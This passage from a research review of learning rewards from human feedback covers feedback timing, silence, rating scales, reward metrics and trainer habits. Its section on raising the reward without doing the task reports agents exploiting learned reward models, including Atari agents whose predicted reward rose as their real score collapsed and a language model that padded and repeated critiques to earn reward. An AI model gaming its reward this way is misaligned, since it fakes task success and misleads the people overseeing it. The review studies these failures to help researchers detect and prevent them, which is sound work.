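For Mountain Car, every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was assumed to be equally likely. The table below gives the credits for a key press when each step lasts 0.15 seconds. The predictions in the last column are invented for the example.

| Time before the key press | Part within 0.2–0.6 s | Credit | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | 0 s | 0 | 0.8 |
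| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0 |

The model's combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.175. If the key press is worth 1, the error is 0.825, and the program corrects the model using the features of the last three steps in the table, weighted by their credits. The most recent step has no effect because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

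Under this rule, Ana's stroke for clip A gives a credit of 0.375 to the step in which the cup passed the laptop. Ben starts his stroke a full second late, so that step gets no credit and his verdict applies only to later steps. A density with a long tail, such as the gamma curve that Knox and Stone also show, would give that step a small share.

Strokes are harder to time than key presses because they take longer to make. Ana's 13-centimetre stroke lasts 1.3 seconds. If the program times it from when she lifts the pen, her delay grows from 0.4 to 1.7 seconds, and the timing is worst for the clips she likes most. The program should therefore record when the pen touches down, even though it can't measure the stroke's length until she lifts it.

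*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives typical feedback delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. People training a robot controller in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) took about 0.66 seconds, and the frowns and nods that Cui and colleagues studied took about 1.5 seconds. Delays also depend on the teacher and on how complex the situation is (*Human AI interaction loop training*, 2020). The best density to assume for the delay is still unclear, according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021).

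Ignoring the delay in human feedback can be worse than having no feedback. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), feedback hurt existing algorithms when they treated it as immediate. The paper's method allows for random delays and worked even when the assumed delays differed from the actual ones, so a rough estimate of the delay may be enough.

One simpler remedy, used in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, is to apply each reaction to the step a fixed time earlier, then spread it further back with eligibility traces, which are fading records of past steps. Another, described in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is for the program to pause after every step and wait for a reaction. Pausing removes the uncertainty about timing, but it doesn't work for tasks a robot can't interrupt, such as pouring a drink.

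### What silence means

If neither Ana nor Ben draws anything after a fourth clip, a rule based on length would score the clip 0, lower than any stroke, and so treat silence as the strongest disapproval. TAMER would learn nothing from the silence. Either approach could be wrong, because some trainers react mainly to good actions and others mainly to bad ones.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe these habits with three numbers. A trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action they consider right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent about one they consider wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence after an action that really is right is then

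(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

and after a wrong one it is εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻. If ε is 0.1 and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence has a different meaning for each type of trainer:

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance that a silent response followed a right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 18% |
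| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) uses these probabilities to update its estimate of which action is right in each situation. SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance, but a version called I-SABL infers them from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If the trainer usually praises that action and ignores the others, I-SABL starts to treat silence elsewhere as criticism. Both algorithms learn the correct actions directly, without computing a reward.

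Volunteers trained a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at 12 places around the screen. They mostly praised the dog in 125 of 227 training sessions, used both praise and criticism in 93, mostly criticised in six, and rarely reacted in three. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common. In later studies with paid online workers, about 86% of 519 sessions contained plenty of both praise and criticism, and only four contained mostly criticism. Trainers therefore seem to use silence as approval only rarely, at least in this task.

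SABL taught the dog every correct response in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers to average. But that version of SABL assumed that trainers praised and criticised equally often, so, like the other two, it learned nothing from silence. Its advantage must have come from other differences. For instance, it used only the last reaction to each action, which let trainers correct mistakes, while the other two added all the reactions together.

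Comparing I-SABL with SABL is a better test of whether silence is useful. I-SABL reached a perfect score in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Inferring the meaning of silence helps most when the trainer mostly praises, as happened in about three quarters of the sessions in that study, so the gain would probably be smaller for the online workers.

A trainer's silence can also change meaning during training. In the first volunteer study, people switched from mostly praising to both praising and criticizing in about 7% of sessions, perhaps because mistakes had become rare enough to single out. *Human AI interaction loop training* notes that teachers often stop praising an agent that keeps acting correctly. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay fixed, so it could wrongly treat a satisfied trainer's silence as criticism.

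### Finer scales and inconsistent scores

A finer scale lets a trainer express more, but only if the trainer uses it consistently. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested scales with two to eight levels on a simulated running task and found that three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. One of the researchers gave all the ratings, and each scale had only three runs, so the exact limits mean little. In tests with perfectly consistent, computer-generated ratings, more levels helped on one task and hurt on another, so human inconsistency isn't the only problem with fine scales.

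The method adapts to strict and generous trainers by matching the proportion of clips each one calls good. If Ben calls two clips out of ten "good", the program sets the boundary so that the two clips with the highest predicted rewards count as good. In a study with 20 people, good-or-bad ratings worked about as well as choosing between two clips, or better. Rating was also faster, at 14 ratings a minute compared with 8.7 choices.

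Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked people to compare two robot motions with a slider instead of simply choosing one or "about equal". The slider ran from −1 to 1. If r is the difference in reward between the motions and δ the largest possible difference, their model of the answer is

ψ = r / (αδ), cut off at −1 and 1

α describes how readily a person moves the slider to the end. If r is 5 and δ is 10, someone with α = 1 moves it to 0.5, while someone with α = 0.5 moves it all the way to 1. The robot estimates α together with the reward, so it corrects for differences in how people use the slider.

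In simulations, the slider improved the match between learned and true reward weights from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions, where 1 is perfect. In two studies with 18 and 14 people, rewards learned from the slider also predicted people's later answers better, but people gave those answers with a slider too, which may have favoured it. Participants did not rate the resulting robot motions significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice slightly easier.

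Liu and colleagues turned scores from 0 to 10 into comparisons between whole episodes and trusted large differences more than small ones. The better of two episodes gets the label 1 − α/2 instead of 1, where

α = 1 / (|s₁ − s₂| + 2)²

A difference of 5 points gives a label of 0.99, and a difference of half a point gives 0.92. Labels never fall below 0.875 under this formula, although the paper describes labels for similar scores as approaching 0.5, which would mean no preference. The formula therefore reduces the influence of close scores only a little. When the researchers added moderate random errors to computer-generated scores, the method still did better than treating every comparison as certain. With larger errors, it helped on a button-pressing task but not on a running task.

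Random scoring errors are easier to handle than a steady drift in the trainer's standards. Knox and Stone expect trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, so a 10-centimetre stroke late in training may reflect better behaviour than the same stroke at the start. Liu and colleagues' interface shows trainers four earlier episodes with their scores, which they can revise. This should help with drift, but Liu and colleagues tried it with only a few people.

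### Raising the reward without doing the task

The agent maximises the predicted reward, including its errors, whatever the scoring rule. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 equally good motions, each with a true value of 0.5, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The motion with the highest predicted reward will score about 0.75 on average. The extra 0.25 is entirely error, and it grows as the robot searches more motions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model can fit its training data well and still fail as a target, because optimisation pushes the agent towards the model's mistakes.

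An agent could also exploit a decoder that reads live reactions. If near misses make Ana draw long strokes of relief, an agent rewarded for their length could learn to swerve toward the laptop and turn away at the last moment. With a good-or-bad threshold, the agent would no longer benefit from provoking an extra-long stroke, but it would still benefit from provoking a stroke. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured exploitation of learned reward models.

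Ibarz and colleagues trained reward models for nine Atari games from comparisons between 1.7-second clips, then froze each model and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained while the comparisons continued. The predicted reward rose sharply as the actual game score collapsed. A program with access to the true score made most of the comparisons, so this kind of failure doesn't require human mistakes.

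In some games, human contractors preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call reward pits, where the agent kept repeating a movement that made no progress. Human comparisons clearly gave worse results than the program's in three of the nine games and better results in one.

The researchers found that the agent kept exploiting the reward model only when the model was frozen. When annotators kept comparing new clips, they could rank a trick lower once the agent started using it, much as Cabi and colleagues' annotators drew new curves for behaviour that the reward model had overrated. This works only if someone is watching and the trick does no harm before they notice it.

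*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) looks for such errors before the agent acts. It asks people about imagined behaviour that the model scores highly, an approach that Rahtz and colleagues later used with sketches. It measures how exploitable a model is by the share of neutral or unsafe situations that the model classifies as good. On a simple navigation task, the method made such errors rare, while the comparison models wrongly predicted more reward for continuing past the goal.

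A hand-written rule for interpreting free-form input can be just as easy to exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model learned to write critiques and earned reward when they resembled human critiques. At first the rule measured how many of the human's points the model also made, so the model wrote far too many points. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched points, but after long training the model began repeating the same critique. They then added an instruction to check for repetition.

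## Do the learned rewards match what the trainer meant?

Researchers can't directly observe the reward a trainer has in mind, so they check a learned reward indirectly. They compare its values with a ground-truth reward, test whether it ranks behaviour as a person does, watch how an agent trained on it behaves, or ask the trainer. These checks can produce different results for the same reward.

### Comparing the numbers

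The simplest measure is the average difference between the learned reward and the ground truth over many situations. But two rewards with very different numbers can ask for the same behaviour. Rescaling is one example, and reward shaping is another. Shaping replaces r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state a value of the designer's choosing. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels part of the first. If the episode goes on forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from the same starting state loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that shaping preserves the order of all behaviours only if they share the same starting conditions.

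*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores these harmless differences. It can be computed without training an agent, and it gives an upper bound on how much true reward is lost by following the best policy for the learned reward. In the paper's experiments, the distance predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

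However, EPIC needs a ground-truth reward, and the result can depend on which situations the experimenter includes. A reward model for carrying a cup could be accurate almost everywhere over a desk but badly wrong just above the laptop. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) therefore measured the distance twice in a small grid world, once weighting all situations equally and once using those that a near-optimal agent visits. The learned rewards began to move away from the ground-truth reward after 400,000 training steps.

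### Comparing the rankings

Muslimani and colleagues' own measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, needs only a person's comparisons between behaviours. It is the score that helped people choose weights for Lunar Lander in Muslimani and colleagues' later study. The formula is a version of Kendall's τ, the score from the taxi study, adjusted for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

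P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have the opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. For example, if a trainer ranks ten pairs of cup-carrying clips without ties, and the reward gives seven the same order, two the opposite order and one a tie, the coefficient is 5/√90, or 0.53.

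A reward can get a perfect score on a few clips and still disagree seriously with the person who ranked them. In an example from the 2025 paper, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Almost anyone would rank the three in that order. But a car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes once averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while the person may prefer to stay parked. The coefficient can include such mixtures of outcomes, but only if someone thinks to ask the person about them.

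The coefficient also needs plenty of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to predict which rewards would produce racing agents that people preferred, and found it reliable only above a certain number of comparisons. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40, which was probably too few.

Learned rewards vary widely on this measure. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five learning methods on three simulated movement tasks, using the true reward in place of a person. The paper's method scored between 0.60 and 0.72. White and colleagues' rating-based reinforcement learning scored 0.26 on walking and very close to zero on running and standing.

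### Correct rankings and a spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a reward can rank recorded clips almost perfectly and still produce terrible behaviour. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on more than 52,000 comparisons each. A program with access to the true reward supplied the answers, so human error can't explain the results:

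| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The trained feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, because in nearly all the recordings the spoon approached the mouth from in front. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth, so that a spoon 30 centimetres away earns −30 and one at the mouth earns 0. A reward model that learns "further towards the back of the head is better" can give the same rewards for every position in front of the face. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

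The recordings contained too few examples of this mistake for the ranking test to reveal it. A reward model trained with a ranking loss on sketched curves could have the same problem. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and repeated rounds of feedback, similar to how Cabi and colleagues repeatedly collected new sketches. For the reaching robot, removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds also helped a lot.

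### Watching the agent and asking the trainer

Anyone watching the feeding robot would have noticed the problem, which is the main argument for judging a reward by the behaviour it produces. But an agent can also behave badly because it failed to learn how to maximise the reward. To find out which had happened, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the badly behaved agent and one trained on the true reward. The badly behaved agent scored 277 and the other scored 124, so the fault was in the learned reward.

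Good behaviour doesn't guarantee a good reward either. A robot whose reward ignores laptops will still carry a cup well across a desk with no laptop on it. Muslimani and colleagues add that training an agent for every test takes a lot of resources, and that designers may end up tuning the reward to one learning algorithm or environment.

A trainer can object to something the experimenter didn't think to measure. But a trainer sees only a few situations and can misjudge how the teaching went, as the AIBO owners did when they felt that the robot understood them.

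Metz and colleagues suggest testing the feedback itself. Asking a trainer to rate the same clip several times will reveal inconsistency, such as scores of 3, then 7, then 5. It won't reveal that a trainer always gives 7 to clips that deserve 5, because measuring that bias requires a reference set of correct answers.

### Praise, guidance and changing habits

A mismatch can also arise when trainers use rewards differently from how the algorithm assumes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning. People dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these messages as feedback. All but one person taught Sophie the task, although a software error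 interrupted four sessions.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought praise worked better. Others may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

People also used rewards to point out what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, where it couldn't have been part of anything Sophie had done well. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

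Q-learning credits such a reward to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie turns to the shelf, and the trainer gives the bowl a reward of 1 to mean "pick this up". If all values start at zero, the study's settings raise the value of turning to the shelf to 0.3 and leave the value of picking up the bowl at zero. Sophie becomes more likely to turn to the shelf, but no more likely to pick up the bowl.

People changed their habits as they learned how Sophie worked. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Several said they gave more rewards after realising that rewards helped. Akalin and Loutfi report that feedback usually declines, so the trend probably depends on what trainers see.

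Generous praise is risky when an agent adds up its rewards. Suppose a virtual dog must take two steps to reach a goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for stepping back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while pacing back and forth on the first step forever earns about 2.9. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people tried to teach simple learners to follow a trail across a three-by-three grid, and the learners often found loops that earned unlimited reward without finishing the task. With TAMER, the dog would step forward both times because TAMER uses only the trainer's immediate response to choose each action.

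### The same step, praised or scolded

Many reward models assume that a trainer will always score the same action in the same situation the same way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with paid online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers scored every step on a slider labelled from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

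The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third episode it always took the detour. The workers therefore scored an identical first step after seeing different histories:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
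| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. A model whose only inputs are the situation and the action would have to predict the same score for all three groups. If the groups were equally large, fitting the averages by regression would give a score of about −6, which would discourage the detour even for a dog that was still trampling the green squares.

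MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people score an action by how much it improves on the agent's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward expected if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 9. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, but 5 − 9 = −4 for a dog that has learned the best route, even though the trainer wants the same thing in both cases. The advantage of the best route also falls to zero as the dog settles on it, which could explain why trainers stop praising good behaviour.

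Their algorithm, COACH, uses each score to adjust the policy directly, so it learns which actions to take without learning a reward. They used it to train a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours. They also report a case in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour because the trainer's praise dwindled.

Hilpert and colleagues found both ways of judging in their participants' written answers. Some participants compared the robot with its earlier self ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), while others compared it with the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). A decoder cannot determine from a raised thumb alone which comparison the trainer made.

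### What a touch means, and whose it is

Touch has a similar problem, because people touch a robot in the same way for different reasons. Yohanan and MacLean (2011), in *The Role of Affective Touch in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave 30 people a furry, lap-sized robot and asked how they would touch it while feeling each of nine emotions. Participants rated 30 gestures from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), then performed the likely ones on camera.

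Resting a hand on the robot without moving it was the likeliest gesture both for feeling depressed (4.40) and for feeling relaxed (4.63). More detailed measurements would hardly have helped:

| Gesture and emotion | Duration | Pressure, from 1 (light) to 3 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Resting hand, depressed | 5.59 s | 1.77 |
| Resting hand, relaxed | 5.83 s | 1.69 |
| One stroke, depressed | 1.60 s | 2.10 |
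| One stroke, relaxed | 1.57 s | 1.94 |
| One stroke, excited | 0.82 s | 2.36 |

The length of a stroke seems to reflect how calm or agitated people are more than whether they feel good or bad. A decoder that treated long strokes as praise would therefore reward the robot whenever its owner was quietly miserable. Criticism might also be scarce, since no emotion made hitting or slapping likely, and the averages were below 2 even for distress.

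The robot didn't move during the study, and Yohanan and MacLean told participants to imagine that it hadn't caused their emotions. The results are therefore direct evidence about how moods affect touch, but only indirect evidence about how people would judge a robot's actions. A real owner's mood may also have nothing to do with the robot, though, and a decoder would have to separate that mood from the owner's judgment of what the robot did.

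People also have recognisable styles of touch. *Different Strokes and Different Folks* (Cang, Bucci and colleagues, 2015) recorded six gestures on a pressure-sensitive fabric. A program identified which of ten people was touching the fabric 78.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second study with 16 people, some of whose touches were on a robot that moved as if breathing, it was right 80.3% of the time. When trained on one gesture at a time, the program identified people best from the resting hand, a gesture that fits both depression and relaxation. Its accuracy with that gesture was 92.7% in the first study and 93.8% in the second.

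These figures probably overstate how well the program would recognise someone on another day. Cang and colleagues cut each recording into two-second pieces, so the program could train on one piece and be tested on the next. They also told people which gesture to make, and nobody was trying to communicate anything.

Personal style can be a source of error or a useful clue for a reward decoder. If one member of a household presses hard and also dislikes most of what the robot does, a shared decoder may learn that firm pressure means disapproval, then misread everyone else who presses hard. A robot that can recognise who is touching it can use a separate decoder for each person, as Austermann and Yamada did for the AIBO owners.

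### Training the trainer

Designers can also try to teach trainers to give better rewards. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices taught a robot arm to reach a point. They used a slider to set a reward for each of eight combinations of hand position and movement. During practice, only half of them saw a second bar that showed the ideal reward.

The ideal reward came from a formula that penalises distance from the target and large movements:

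reward = −0.01 × (distance² + movement²)

with both measured in millimetres. If the hand is 50 millimetres from the target and moves 50 millimetres, the reward is −50, whether it lands on the target or moves directly away from it. The benefit of moving the right way appears only in later rewards. Many people would naturally score the two movements differently, and the training taught them not to.

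After practice, the guided group's errors in setting rewards fell by 83%, and the robot's path error fell by 89%. The unguided group didn't improve significantly. The guided group's reward errors also fell by 64% on a second skill, reaching a line, which they hadn't practised with guidance. The robot's path error on that skill fell by 70%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), although the paper's abstract presents it as an effect of the guidance. Sun and colleagues suggest that several different policies can do equally well on this task, which would make path error a poor measure. The second skill also used a formula much like the first, so the study doesn't show that people would get better at setting rewards for a very different task.

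The training clearly helped people give the rewards the algorithm needed, but it brought them closer to a reward the researchers had already written. Someone who wants a cup carried in their own way would have no such reward to copy.

Trainers also adjust their teaching to what they think the robot is learning, and they can be wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compares 20 earlier papers by when the robot learned and when it appeared to learn. In three of them, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its gaze or scripted responses made it seem to learn, and people exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it. A trainer's belief that the robot has learned what they meant is therefore weak evidence that it has.

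When robots learned only after the teaching had ended, people tended to give repetitive examples that covered too few situations. In one study, people cared more about variety when the robot changed position between demonstrations, even though it learned no sooner. The 20 papers all came from one survey's reference list and used different robots and tasks, so comparing them is better for suggesting causes than for establishing them.

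A robot could instead show the trainer what it has learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, knife and cup around a plate. In two of the five conditions, each round begins with the robot showing two table settings and marking the one it currently prefers. If it marks the wrong one, the trainer can see that the learned preference is wrong before the robot acts on it.

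### Whose intention the studies tested

Sun and colleagues decided the right answer themselves, as other researchers have. The table compares the main systems for learning from free-form input. In face valuing and Spatial Interface Valuing, the reward itself comes from a button or key.

| System | Who gave the input | Who set the right answer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sketching (Cabi and colleagues) | Several annotators | Researchers chose the task, annotators judged progress | Robot's success: 80% for lifting and 60% for stacking familiar objects |
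| Sketches of imagined videos (Rahtz and colleagues) | Contractors, one of whom drew the first 500 sketches | Researchers, with a fixed scale | Apples eaten: two of three on average |
| Pushes (Bajcsy and colleagues) | 10 participants | Researchers, who showed the desired path | Distance from that path: smaller than with impedance control |
| Extended corrections (Zhang and Dragan) | 26 students | Researchers | Distance from the ideal path: clearly smaller in one of two scenes |
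| FERL (Bobu and colleagues) | One expert, then 12 non-experts | Researchers, who named the features | Error in the features: far below an untrained network's |
| Unified learning (Mehta and Losey) | 15 participants | Researchers | Lost reward: lower than all three rivals on one of three tasks |
| AIBO games (Austermann and Yamada) | 10 participants | The rules of the games | Praise and criticism told apart: 96% |
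| Facial feedback (Li and colleagues) | 561 museum visitors | The visitors, by key press | Prediction of the key: easier when visitors exaggerated |
| Face valuing (Veeriah and colleagues) | One well-trained user | The user, by button | Button presses: 137, against 624 without the face |
| Spatial Interface Valuing (Alonso) | Apparently one user | The user, by key press | Key presses: about half as many as without gestures |
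| EMPATHIC (Cui and colleagues) | 17 observers, then 10 friends of the researchers | Researchers, who fixed the rewards | Ranking of three objects: better than chance |
| Interaction-Grounded Learning | Nobody, the feedback was simulated | Labels in the dataset | Digits named correctly: 82%, against 86% with the true reward |

Eleven of these systems used input from people. In seven, the researchers or the rules of a game fixed the right answer in advance. Reward sketching is a mixed case, because the annotators used their own judgement about a goal that someone else had chosen. In the other three, the person giving the input decided what was right, and two of those systems apparently had a single user each.

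Assigning the goal gives the researchers a known answer, which they need to calculate an error. It also makes the trainer's job easier, especially when participants see the ideal path first. The studies with assigned goals therefore test how well a person can pass on a goal that somebody else has defined.

The museum study is the only large study that compared the decoder's output with the trainers' own opinions, and the trainers could record those opinions only roughly because they had just two keys.
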